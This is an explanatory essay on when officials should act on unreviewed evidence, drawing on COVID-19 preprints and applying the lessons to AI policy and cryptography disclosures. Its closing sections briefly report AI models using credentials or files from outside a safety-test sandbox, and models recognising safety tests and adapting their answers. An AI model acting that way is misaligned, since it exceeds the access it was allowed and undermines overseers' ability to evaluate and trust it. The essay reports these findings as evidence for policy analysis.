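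The FDA's advisers met on 17 September. Jonathan Sterne, a Bristol statistician and co-author of the *Lancet* article, explained to them how observational studies of vaccines can mislead. The advisers voted 16–2 against boosters for everyone aged 16 and over, then 18–0 in favour of boosters for people over 65 and others at high risk of severe disease. The FDA authorized boosters for those groups on 22 September and added people with frequent exposure at work, such as nurses and teachers.

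CDC's committee met the next day. It voted 15–0 to recommend boosters for people over 65 but 9–6 against recommending them for workers, because young, healthy workers still had good protection against severe illness. Within hours, Walensky overruled the vote on workers and accepted the committee's other recommendations. She had the authority to do so, and her decision matched the FDA's, but there was little evidence that a healthy 25-year-old teacher needed a third dose.

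A randomized trial soon answered the narrower question of whether boosters worked. Pfizer announced on 21 October that, among about 10,000 people, 5 had fallen ill with COVID-19 after a booster compared with 109 after a placebo, a reduction of 95.6%. The effect was as large as the Israeli study had suggested, although the critics' objections to that study were sound. The trial could not show how long the effect lasted or whether boosters prevented deaths in younger people.

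By 19 November both agencies had opened boosters to all adults, and Omicron emerged a week later. Supporters of the August plan could cite Omicron as vindication, although the officials had not predicted it and a booster given in late September would have lost much of its effect against infection by the end of December. The officials' clearest mistake was to name a week for the rollout. They could have said only that they expected to need boosters and were preparing supplies. Naming a week meant that any FDA approval would look like obedience to the president and any limit would look like a defeat for him.

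### The UK's Omicron boosters

Britain began offering boosters in September 2021 to people over 50 and those at higher risk, six months after their second dose. On 29 November, two days after the country confirmed its first Omicron cases, JCVI advised offering boosters to all adults and cutting the interval to three months.

Nobody had yet measured how well any vaccine worked against Omicron. JCVI knew that the variant had many mutations in the protein that the vaccines target, that boosters greatly raised antibody levels, and that they had restored protection against Delta. The boosters it was bringing forward were also already in use. The vaccine shortage of late 2020 had ended, so giving one person an early booster did not deprive anyone else of a vaccine.

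On 10 December the UK Health Security Agency, which had replaced Public Health England, released the first estimates, based on 581 Omicron cases. The team posted them as a preprint four days later. On 12 December Johnson announced that every adult in England would be able to get a booster by the end of the month, and warned that the NHS would have to postpone other appointments. Andrews, Stowe and Lopez Bernal (2022) reported the final results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March.

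| Effectiveness of a Pfizer booster against symptomatic Omicron | After two AstraZeneca doses | After two Pfizer doses |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint, 581 cases, from two weeks after the booster | 71% (42%–86%) | 76% (56%–86%) |
| Journal, 886,774 cases, two to four weeks after | 62% (62%–63%) | 67% (67%–68%) |
| Journal, ten or more weeks after | 40% (38%–41%) | 46% (45%–47%) |

The preprint's estimates were about nine percentage points too high, but its confidence intervals included the later figures. News reports that gave "70% to 75%" without those intervals made the finding sound much more certain than it was. The preprint also could not have detected the decline after ten weeks, because Omicron had not been in the country that long.

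The journal's very narrow intervals need some caution too. Andrews and colleagues compared people who had symptoms and tested positive with people who had symptoms and tested negative. This helps to deal with differences in who seeks a test. For people who had received two AstraZeneca doses and then a Pfizer booster two to four weeks before, the raw calculation is:

- Boosted: 49,169 Omicron cases ÷ 114,050 negative tests = 0.43.
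- Unvaccinated: 101,109 Omicron cases ÷ 107,238 negative tests = 0.94.
- Odds ratio: 0.43 ÷ 0.94 = 0.46, so effectiveness is 54%.

Adjusting for age, region, test date and other factors raised this to 62%. The adjustment had a much larger effect at ten or more weeks, raising the estimate from 9% to 40%. One likely reason is that most people reached ten weeks only when Omicron was already widespread, so an unadjusted comparison makes their boosters look nearly useless. The adjustment is reasonable, but the estimate's interval of 38% to 41% does not include the uncertainty about whether the adjustment was the right size.

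JCVI's decision of 29 November seems sound on either set of figures. Two Pfizer doses were only 9% effective against symptomatic Omicron by 25 weeks, and two AstraZeneca doses had no measurable effect from 20 weeks. Because the booster's effect also faded, people gained most from having it just before the wave. Waiting even for the December preprint would have delayed the decision by nearly two weeks.

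Although protection was fading, the Health Security Agency reported on 7 January 2022 that after three months boosters were still about 90% effective at keeping people over 65 out of hospital. JCVI advised against a fourth dose for the time being. In February it recommended one that spring for people over 75, care home residents and those with weak immune systems.

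## How often preprints changed and whether guidance was corrected

The ranking of two vaccines in the Scottish study of first doses reversed between the preprint and the journal version, while the British estimates for Omicron boosters fell only modestly. Several teams have compared larger numbers of preprints with their journal versions to see how common such changes were, and one team also checked what happened to the official guidance that cited the preprints.

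### Six hundred preprints in American guidance

In *Natural Language Processing to Assess the Role of Preprints*, Evans, Angelli-Nichols and colleagues collected 600 preprints cited in two series of US government documents, the Department of Homeland Security's Master Question List (February 2020 to February 2021) and a weekly COVID-19 report from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (November 2020 to September 2021).

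A program matched the sentences in each preprint's abstract to those in the journal abstract and flagged the differences. The team then decided which differences were significant, compared those with the guidance, and checked whether officials had updated it.

| Stage | Preprints |
|---|---|
| Cited in the two series | 600 |
| Published in a journal during the study period | 486 |
| Had changes flagged for review | 464 |
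| Had a change that could alter guidance | 105 |
| Had a change that did bear on the guidance | 44 |
| Had a relevant change and were updated | 9 |

The significant changes included conclusions about whether treatments and restrictions worked, basic facts about the virus, and how vaccines compared against new variants. In most of the 61 cases where such a change made no difference, the guidance was less detailed than the finding. For example, if a document states only that boosters help, officials do not need to rewrite it when an estimate falls from 71% to 62%. Officials also tended to give cautious advice when sources conflicted, so a change in one paper seldom altered that advice.

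About one cited preprint in 14 therefore changed in a way that affected guidance, a fairly low rate. The record on corrections is much worse. The nine updates covered either 20% of the 44 papers or 9% of the wider 105, but it is unclear which group they came from. An outdated line in the Master Question List does less damage than a bad treatment rule, but its readers could not tell which lines were out of date.

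The study has two main weaknesses. Evans and colleagues compared only abstracts, so although the program caught nearly every significant change that a human reader found, they would have missed a new caveat or a corrected table further into a paper. They also had no journal version to compare for 114 preprints. The share of cited preprints with a potentially important change was therefore between 17.5%, if none of those 114 contained a claim that needed changing, and 36.5%, if all of them did.

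### What the other comparisons measured

*Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) examined preprints published in a journal by the end of April 2020. Four readers judged how much each abstract's conclusions had changed. *Robustness of evidence reported in preprints during peer review* (Nelson, Ye and colleagues, 2022) tracked the figures given for fatality rates, new infections and the basic reproduction number.

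Two other comparisons covered randomized trials. In one, researchers whose running review of COVID-19 drug trials informed WHO's guidelines checked the methods and results of 74 trials. The other, *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19*, covered trials posted in 2021.

| Comparison | Pairs | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Brierley and colleagues | 87 on COVID-19, 97 on other subjects | Major change to a conclusion in 17% of COVID-19 abstracts and 7% of others; one outright reversal |
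| Nelson and colleagues | 100, containing 1,606 estimates | 11% of estimates deleted; values changed by 6% on average |
| Running review of drug trials | 74 | 57% had a discrepancy in key methods or results; overall risk of bias changed for one trial |
| *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* | 119 | 55% differed in some way; main conclusion changed in two |

The 17% rate of major changes and the rate of two in 119 conflict less than they appear to. Brierley and colleagues counted any distinct change to a main conclusion, including added findings. A trial usually tests whether a treatment works, and its design is fixed by the time its authors write it up. In Popular Science's *‘Preliminary research’ on COVID has been surprisingly solid*, Jonathon Coates, one of Brierley's co-authors, said that reviewers often accepted a conclusion but wanted its language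 toned down.

Nelson and colleagues report a correlation above 0.99 between the preprint and journal estimates. That figure is less impressive given that the estimates ranged from about one in a million to hundreds of thousands. With a range that wide, a reproduction number that rose from 2 to 3 between preprint and publication would barely lower the correlation, although the change would matter a great deal to a government.

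The average change of 6% is more informative. A change of that size in Report 9's fatality rate would move the rough calculation of 474,000 British deaths up or down by about 28,000, which would not have changed the case for a lockdown. But some estimates changed much more, mostly counts of infections that authors updated as the epidemic grew. Ian Hutchins, who led the study, said in *Most preprint studies of COVID-19 hold up through peer-review* (Barncard, 2022) that how much change policymakers should accept may depend on the stakes.

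The drug-trial reviewers also ran 60 meta-analyses with and without preprints, and the direction of the result differed in only two. One concerned ivermectin six months after its first trial appeared. The drug seemed to spare 27 in every 1,000 patients from a ventilator when preprints were included, but only 2 in every 1,000 when they were excluded. In another case, preprints helped by raising the certainty from low to moderate that tocilizumab and similar drugs reduced deaths. Excluding all preprints would have avoided a false impression about ivermectin but weakened the case for a drug that saves lives.

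### Why agreement does not show that a finding is right

The French hydroxychloroquine study appeared on medRxiv and in a journal at almost the same time. Its two versions would have matched closely in any of these comparisons, but its conclusion was unsupported. The preprint by He and colleagues on transmission before symptoms also reached a journal with its calculation error uncorrected, and *The Lancet*'s referees missed the faults in Surgisphere's data.

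The drug-trial reviewers found four retracted trials, three of which had appeared in journals. *An evaluation of the preprints* (Sterian, Samra and colleagues, 2024) followed 76 preprints from the 2022 mpox outbreak and found that quality was low in both the preprint and published versions.

A change between versions does not prove that the preprint was wrong, because researchers may have added patients. Nelson and colleagues found that confidence intervals narrowed by about 7% on average, typically because samples had grown. Brierley and colleagues warned that they had not isolated the effect of peer review, since authors also revise after comments from colleagues, and some post a preprint only after a journal has reviewed it.

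### Which preprints these rates describe

Journals published 81% of the preprints cited in the American guidance. Evans and colleagues compare this with a global estimate of 21.1% for COVID-19 preprints. They report an odds ratio of 3.53, but the two percentages give a ratio of about 16. Officials or their staff seem to have chosen papers that were more likely than average to pass peer review.

The gap between 81% and 21% probably overstates the real difference, because the share of preprints that get published rises with time. In early 2022, a co-founder of bioRxiv and medRxiv said that journals had published half of the COVID-19 preprints from 2020, according to Popular Science. Of the randomized trials posted in 2021, 78% were published. Still, a publication rate for papers that officials had already selected can't be applied to new preprints in general.

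Every comparison in the table also leaves out preprints that never reached a journal. These include two of the most harmful, Elgazzar's ivermectin trial and the Surgisphere preprint that circulated in Peru. Brierley and colleagues' sample was especially narrow because journals had published only 4% of COVID-19 preprints by the study's cutoff date.

There is some evidence that unpublished preprints are not much worse as a group. *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles* reports that published and unpublished trial preprints had broadly similar characteristics. Nelson and colleagues found that experts' quality scores for 67 preprints did not predict publication. But that sample is small, and an expert who scores a fabricated trial from its manuscript may well give it a good score.

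### Two days to withdraw a preprint

Readers of an openly posted paper can correct it much faster than a journal can. *Uncanny similarity of unique inserts in the 2019-nCoV spike protein to HIV-1* (Pradhan, Pandey and colleagues, 2020), posted on 31 January 2020, claimed that four short stretches of protein in the new virus resembled parts of HIV and that this was unlikely to be a coincidence.

Other scientists showed on Twitter, some of them the same day, that the match with HIV was a coincidence. One of the matching stretches was only six amino acids long. Proteins are built from 20 kinds of amino acid, so there are 20⁶, or 64 million, possible sequences of that length. Public databases contain many billions of amino acids, so most short sequences will match something by chance. Trevor Bedford, who studies viral evolution in Seattle, found matches in the parasites that cause malaria and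 cryptosporidiosis, according to Science Feedback's *No, “HIV insertions” were not identified in the 2019 coronavirus*. He also found nearly all of the supposed insertions in a related bat virus.

Pradhan and colleagues withdrew the preprint after two days and said they would revise it in response to the comments. By then the website ZeroHedge had used it to suggest that the virus was a bioweapon. *Baseless Conspiracy Theories Claim New Coronavirus Was Bioengineered*, a FactCheck.org article, describes another site that repeated the HIV claim well after the withdrawal.

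### The Santa Clara antibody study

*COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues, 2020) reported that 50 of 3,330 residents tested in early April, or 1.5%, were positive for antibodies. The first version, posted on 17 April, estimated that between 2.49% and 4.16% of the county's population had been infected, 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases.

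If so many people had already had the virus, it was far less deadly than governments believed. In its revised version, the team calculated a fatality rate of 0.17%, about a fifth of the rate in Report 9. With that rate, the simple calculation for Britain gives about 90,000 deaths instead of 474,000.

The main problem was false positives. A test that wrongly gave a positive result 1.5% of the time would produce about 50 positives among 3,330 people who had never been infected, and 50 is the number the team found. For the first version, the team had results from about 400 blood samples known to be negative, two of which had tested positive. That suggests an error rate of 0.5%, but with so few samples the true rate could have been as high as 1.8%.

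The team had also recruited participants through Facebook advertisements, which may have attracted people who suspected they had been ill. Adjusting the sample to match the county's population roughly doubled the estimate. Andrew Gelman, a Columbia statistician, pointed out in the Chance article *Assessing Evidence vs. Truth in the Coronavirus Pandemic* that adjusting by zip code was bound to be unreliable, because the county had 58 zip codes and the study had only 50 positive tests.

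Critics raised these problems within days. *Estimating COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (Bennett and Steyvers, 2020), a reanalysis completed by 25 April, produced lower estimates. An expert review in Johns Hopkins University's Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium, *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, concluded that the data did not support the claim of dramatic under-reporting.

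On 27 April Bendavid and colleagues released a revision that included results from 3,324 known negative samples. It estimated the infected share at 2.8%, with a confidence interval of 1.3% to 4.7%, or 26 to 95 infections for every confirmed case. Gelman thought the interval was still much too narrow. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* reports that two outside reanalyses gave ranges of 0.27% to 3.21% and 0% to 2.1%.

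Open review partly worked for the preprint by Bendavid and colleagues. In ten days, critics got the team to gather better data and acknowledge more uncertainty, which few journals could have managed. But the team kept its main conclusion, and nobody had the authority to make them change it. They had also promoted the first version on national television. The preprint drew 587 comments and coverage from 451 news outlets, and four policy documents cited it. A journal later published the study.

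### When readers miss errors

Both preprints made startling claims about an urgent subject, and readers could check the important steps themselves. *Reliability of citations of medRxiv preprints in articles published on COVID-19* reports that most preprints get no comments on the server, and that a third of the comments on bioRxiv came from the papers' own authors. Scientists also criticize papers on Twitter, as they did in January 2020, but an official who looks only at the server may never see that criticism.

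Attention to a preprint doesn't help much when its data are private. The preprint of Elgazzar's trial stayed online for eight months, until someone opened the data file. Organized review could reach less famous papers, but Waltman, Pinfield and colleagues (2021) described the schemes for reviewing preprints as "small-scale and experimental" in *Scholarly Communication in Times of Crisis*, and called for more investment in them.

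Even a formal retraction may not reach the people who rely on a paper. Monash Lens' *Retraction inaction* describes an investigation that found most citations of retracted COVID-19 papers were uncritical. Authors continued to cite these papers as evidence that a treatment worked, often long after the retraction.

### Living guidelines and dated confidence

One remedy is a living guideline, in which a standing panel revises individual recommendations as evidence arrives instead of waiting to rewrite the whole document. WHO started one for COVID-19 drugs in September 2020, and Australia's national taskforce updated its treatment guidelines weekly for much of the pandemic. The researchers who conducted WHO's continuously updated review searched for new trials daily, included preprints and watched for retractions.

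WHO's panel changed its advice when the evidence changed. It advised against the antiviral remdesivir in November 2020, then recommended it in April 2022 for people with milder illness who were at high risk of hospitalisation, four months after a trial in such patients was published. But it was not always quick. It recommended tocilizumab on 6 July 2021, almost five months after RECOVERY's preprint and six months after the NHS adopted the drug. By then researchers had pooled 27 trials, so WHO's advice was better supported than the NHS's decision, but many patients had fallen ill in the meantime.

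Updating a document often doesn't ensure that its older entries are corrected. The Master Question List was also a running document, yet Evans and colleagues found very few corrections. Staff can easily add this week's papers without rechecking last month's. Oikonomidi, Boutron and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints*, called for real-time links between the versions of a study. With such links, officials could at least see which entries to check, though the links would not help them find a flawed preprint that nobody had revised.

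Advisers can also date their conclusions and state how confident they are. NERVTAG did this when it revised its view of Alpha's severity, and SAGE did so for Omicron's severity in December 2021. Readers who compared the documents could see that the assessment had changed and which version was current.

There is little direct evidence that these labels improved decisions. They would work better if each judgement came with a list of the studies behind it. An official who knows only that confidence was "medium" in December cannot tell whether a paper's withdrawal in January should lower that rating.

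## When to act before review, applied to AI findings

Suppose an official receives an unreviewed finding that has probability p of being right. Acting on it early brings a benefit B if it is right and does harm C if it is wrong. The expected benefit is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × C, so acting is better than doing nothing when p is greater than C ÷ (B + C). Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published this rule in 1975 to help doctors decide whether to treat a patient before the diagnosis was certain.

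If acting on a false finding would do as much harm as acting on a true one would do good, the official should act when the finding is more than 50% likely to be true. If it would do only a ninth as much harm, the threshold falls to 10%.

### What waiting is worth

Officials can also wait for better data. Suppose a study will settle the question in a month, and D is the benefit lost by waiting. An official who waits gains B − D if the finding is right and loses nothing if it is wrong. Acting now is then better only if p is greater than C ÷ (C + D). D is usually much smaller than B, so p has to be higher than it would if waiting were not an option.

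The table applies both tests to two invented policies. The units could be lives or millions of pounds.

| | Cheap, reversible step | Costly, lasting step |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit if the finding is right | 10 a month for ten months | 10 a month for ten months |
| Cost if it is wrong | 0.5 a month until stopped | 300 at the start |
| Act rather than do nothing if p is above | 5% | 75% |
| Act now rather than wait a month if p is above | 5% | 97% |

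Being able to wait doesn't change the decision on the cheap step, because a month's delay saves at most 0.5 and gives up 10, the same ratio as over the full ten months. But taking the lasting step now risks 300 to gain one month's benefit. If p is 90%, taking it now is worth 60 on average (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300), while waiting is worth 81 (0.9 × 90).

This assumes that a decisive study is coming. If none is coming, waiting only loses benefits, and the first test applies. In a fast-growing epidemic, a month's delay could also lose most of B.

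### What raises p before peer review

One of the first four drugs that RECOVERY tested reduced deaths, so suppose that a promising drug has a 25% chance of working before anyone tests it. Of 400 such drugs, 100 work. A good randomized trial might detect 90 of those and wrongly favour 15 of the 300 that don't work. That makes 105 positive results, of which 90 (86%) are right. The same arithmetic gives very different answers for other kinds of evidence:

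| Evidence for the drug | Chance that it works |
|---|---|
| None yet | 25% |
| A weak study that favours half of all useless drugs | 38% |
| One randomized trial, if 14% of trials are fabricated and all of those report success | 62% |
| One randomized trial whose patient records someone has checked | 86% |
| Two such trials by independent teams | 99% |

The 14% comes from John Carlisle's checks at *Anaesthesia*. That figure may be too high here, because false data do not always favour the drug. Still, access to the raw data could plausibly matter about as much as randomization.

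The last row requires real independence, which the four analyses that found Alpha deadlier lacked because they shared the same records.

### Two drugs

A pessimistic assumption for dexamethasone is that adopting it by mistake would have killed as many patients as it appeared to save in the trial. Adoption was then justified if the drug was more than 50% likely to work. The wait for the paper doesn't change that threshold, because deaths from wrongly adopting the drug and from wrongly delaying it would have accumulated at the same rate. Even a sceptic who gave steroids a 10% chance of working should have raised that to 67% after one ordinary positive trial, and RECOVERY's result for patients on ventilators was much stronger than an ordinary positive result. Given what officials knew, they were right to adopt the drug the same day.

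Hydroxychloroquine is a harder test of the rule because the answer depends on guesses about harm that nobody could check in March 2020. The French study's figure of at most 38% fell below the same 50% threshold. But an official who thought the drug's possible harm was only half its possible benefit would have had a threshold of 33%, and could have defended the authorization.

The better objection to the FDA's authorization is that the government could have released its stockpile mainly through randomized trials, so that many patients still got the drug and doctors found out whether it worked. Britain did this with the RECOVERY trial and had an answer by June. When p is close to the threshold, an action that also produces data is usually better than acting without collecting data or waiting.

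### What lowers C

The 5% threshold for the first table's reversible step applies only if officials reverse the step when it proves to be a mistake. If they never revisit it, the loss from a mistake is 5 instead of 0.5, and acting now is better than waiting only if p is above 33% (5 ÷ 15). This is a realistic worry because Peru kept recommending ivermectin for months after the Surgisphere preprint disappeared, and American officials rarely corrected guidance when the preprints behind it changed.

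Officials can reduce this risk by setting a reassessment date when they announce the policy and naming the results that would make them end it. They can still lose some public trust if they reverse it.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with an AI model. One weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and the other improved on earlier attacks against a cut-down version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. According to the blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), outsiders could easily check the HAWK result by running the code and seeing whether it recovered secret keys. Checking the AES result required formal proofs and experts to confirm that the proofs addressed the right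 question.

On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The same day, the NSA and two other US cyber offices said in *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

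The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* for The Record. The NCSC had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. The agency kept its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems should switch by the end of 2030, but Whitehouse stressed that the deadlines were not optional.

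Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models, and that they had promptly reported these to the US government. The weaknesses did not affect the new post-quantum standards. Both companies were moving up their own switch to those standards, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

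By then outsiders still could not check several basic points:

- which algorithms were affected, and whether the two companies had found the same weakness
- how much easier an attack had become, and whether it needed a quantum computer
- when the companies made the discoveries
- who had verified them for the government, and how

The gaps left people guessing. Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affected both RSA and elliptic curves, the two main methods behind today's web encryption. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that common elliptic curves were probably much weaker than experts had thought, but that RSA might do as a stopgap. Tsai (2026) collected both views in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. A company deciding which systems to replace first would reach a different answer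 depending on which view it followed.

Even so, the rule favours a faster switch. Two companies found weaknesses separately, and two governments took them seriously. This is good evidence, but it is weaker than it appears because Britain heard of the discovery from the United States, and Whitehouse did not explain how his agency had established that it was valid. The companies also decided to move their own systems early, which is persuasive because they would probably not take on that expense for a claim they doubted.

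C is fairly low because governments wanted organizations to make this switch anyway. If the findings matter less than officials think, the loss is the extra cost of hurrying. Soghoian (2026) warned in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that this cost could be considerable, because a rushed upgrade is more expensive than a planned one and can take important systems offline. But delay also does irreversible damage. The NSA said adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to read later, and some devices bought today may be impossible to update. If hurrying costs a fifth of what it would save, the threshold is only 17%.

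That reasoning holds even if outsiders do not know whether the discovery is as serious as officials implied. Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to move quickly.

The NSA's best advice was to build systems that can change algorithms again, which keeps the decision reversible. The new standards could have weaknesses too. On 30 November Anthropic had published research on a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind them. Soghoian reports that outside cryptographers judged it no threat to cryptography in use, and that the US standards agency, NIST, remained confident in the standards. The outside cryptographers could assess the attack because Anthropic had published the work.

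The case for secrecy was much stronger here than when CDC withheld its Provincetown data, because publishing an attack helps attackers. But the companies also withheld their exact discovery dates and set no date for publishing the rest. They could have published a digital fingerprint of their written results, which would have revealed nothing at the time but later proved what they knew by that day. The government could also have named independent cryptographers to review the work in secret and report publicly on how serious the attack was. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets in the meantime.

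### How much evidence AI policy should require

Regulators who insisted on peer review would have to ignore much of the AI research that people send them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on AI rules, found that preprints made up 1,867 of 4,451 citations to research articles, or 41.9%. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, compared with 81% of those cited in the American COVID-19 guidance. This comparison is only suggestive, because commenters chose the AI preprints and government staff chose the COVID-19 ones.

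Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *Science* in July 2025 that AI policy lacks mature ways to decide whether evidence is credible and to weigh conflicting results together. Health policy has formal grading systems for this, such as the one WHO's panel applied to the ivermectin trials. Bommasani and colleagues thought the International AI Safety Report, an expert review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, could do both for AI. Its writers do not rely only on peer review, and also judge sources by their originality, impact and openness about methods and limitations. Openness is the most useful of these criteria, because the French hydroxychloroquine study was original and had an enormous impact, so the other two would not have screened it out.

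In a 2024 article, Bommasani and colleagues had written that "highly committal" policies need strong evidence that the risks are real. This follows from the rule, because such policies have a large C. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) worried that people would use such demands to delay all regulation, as the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had done. They also complained that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had not disclosed ties to industry. The *Science* article did list such ties.

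Casper and colleagues mainly argue that waiting may not produce better evidence. Researchers study harms that are easy to measure, an unprecedented disaster leaves no data beforehand, and companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. If Casper and colleagues are right, the decisive study in the arithmetic above may never arrive unless governments require companies to supply the information.

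They therefore distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. Their 15 proposed process rules include registering advanced models, reporting serious incidents and commissioning independent risk assessments. They accept that limited knowledge can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, makes much the same argument.

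This argument is persuasive for requirements such as registration, which have a low C and help officials estimate p. Independent assessments could cost much more, so labelling a requirement "process" is not enough to justify it. Bommasani and colleagues also want more disclosure, monitoring of released systems and legal protection for outside researchers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls for developers to report information that would generate evidence. The two camps mostly disagree about lasting limits on what companies may build or release.

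The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma", and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adopted the phrase. The international report warned that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary. Its next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), warned of "entrenching ineffective interventions". The new wording is better because an ineffective rule does far more harm if nobody can remove it. The 2025 edition also described a partial solution, in which governments or companies agree in advance which new evidence will trigger which safeguards.

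Others mainly fear burdensome rules built on weak findings. Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wants no new regulatory regime until people understand what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, saying that regulation must be based on empirical evidence. Those who hold this view have a good point about hidden harm, since nobody can count the useful products that a bad rule prevented. But Casado's condition would also delay reporting rules that could help people understand the risks AI adds.

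Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton, make the more basic objection that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are not meaningful, because there are no past cases to calibrate them. Narayanan also co-wrote the *Science* article, so the camps overlap. The objection identifies a real limit of the rule. If a catastrophe would cost 1,000,000 units and preventing it costs 300, the rule recommends acting whenever p is above 0.03%, and nobody can tell 0.03% from 0.003% for an event that has never happened. Almost any frightening claim would then justify almost any policy. But officials who do nothing are also betting that p is low, so the objection is stronger against expensive measures than against cheap ones.

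### Two readings of the pandemic

People who fear delay can point to three British decisions in which waiting for proof was, or would have been, a mistake. The public inquiry thought the first lockdown came at least a week too late. The NHS saved lives by adopting dexamethasone before the trial results were published. JCVI had to lengthen the gap between vaccine doses before anyone had tested the longer gap.

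People who draw the opposite lesson point first to hydroxychloroquine and the ivermectin kits, whose use hindered the trials that could have tested them. They also cite the overestimates in the Omicron scenarios and the mask mandates that officials defended with poor studies.

Both readings are accurate about their own cases. The first is better quantified, because researchers can estimate deaths from delay, while the Treasury never totalled the cost of lockdowns. As a result, delay may look worse by comparison than it was. Both sides also tend to judge decisions by how they turned out. Using dexamethasone would still have been a good decision if later trials had been disappointing, and the French study would have been a poor reason to use hydroxychloroquine even if the drug had worked.

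Nobody appears to have published an extended comparison of pandemic evidence and AI evidence. *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (2025) cites several articles on COVID-19 preprints, but it covers trends in preprint use, not when governments should act on preprints. Casper and colleagues, Hiscott, and Bommasani and colleagues all draw on the history of tobacco. Hiscott concedes that the parallel is limited because some leaders of AI companies publicize the dangers of their own products, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the cryptographic weaknesses. Officials can also learn a lot from the tobacco parallel about the harm done by waiting, but very little about the harm done by acting on a bad study.

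## Where the comparison between COVID-19 and AI evidence fails

### Findings that go out of date

Dexamethasone was the same drug in 2021 as when RECOVERY tested it. But AI developers replace their models every few months, so a careful study can end up describing a system that hardly anyone still uses. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Imperial's pandemic reports and preprints took an average of 202 days to reach a journal. At that pace, a paper on Mythos 5 finished in early June would come out in late December, after Anthropic had released two newer models.

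An AI evaluation's results could also be badly wrong for the current model. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model works inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from other systems. Mythos 5, the June model, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that the rate was 3.3% for Opus 5.5, released in September, and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, the newest model. An official still relying on the Mythos 5 result would have overstated the rate for Mythos 5.2 more than twelvefold.

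The abilities of AI models change quickly. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every part of it, but the leading models scored under 1%. In November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported scores of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra reached 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

COVID-19 findings also became outdated. One vaccine dose protected much less well against Delta than against Alpha, and JCVI shortened the dosing interval within weeks of Delta's arrival. Officials dealing with AI could get more warning, because a developer can let outsiders test a model before releasing it, whereas nobody could study Delta before it infected people. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before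 the release, but the public could not read them until release day.

A finding that a model can do something dangerous also usually applies to its successors, while a finding that no model can do it may hold only until the next release. It is also becoming harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not set an upper limit on what the model could do. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure".

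A model's behavior is less predictable than its capabilities. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model did better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. Officials can't assume that a new model will match its predecessor's good results.

### Models that may notice the test

Unlike a virus, an AI model might behave differently because researchers are measuring it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and found that it usually considered the possibility that it was in a safety test. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, its newer models can often recognize a test too, and notes that unrealistic data or tool responses can reveal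 the test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns more generally that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

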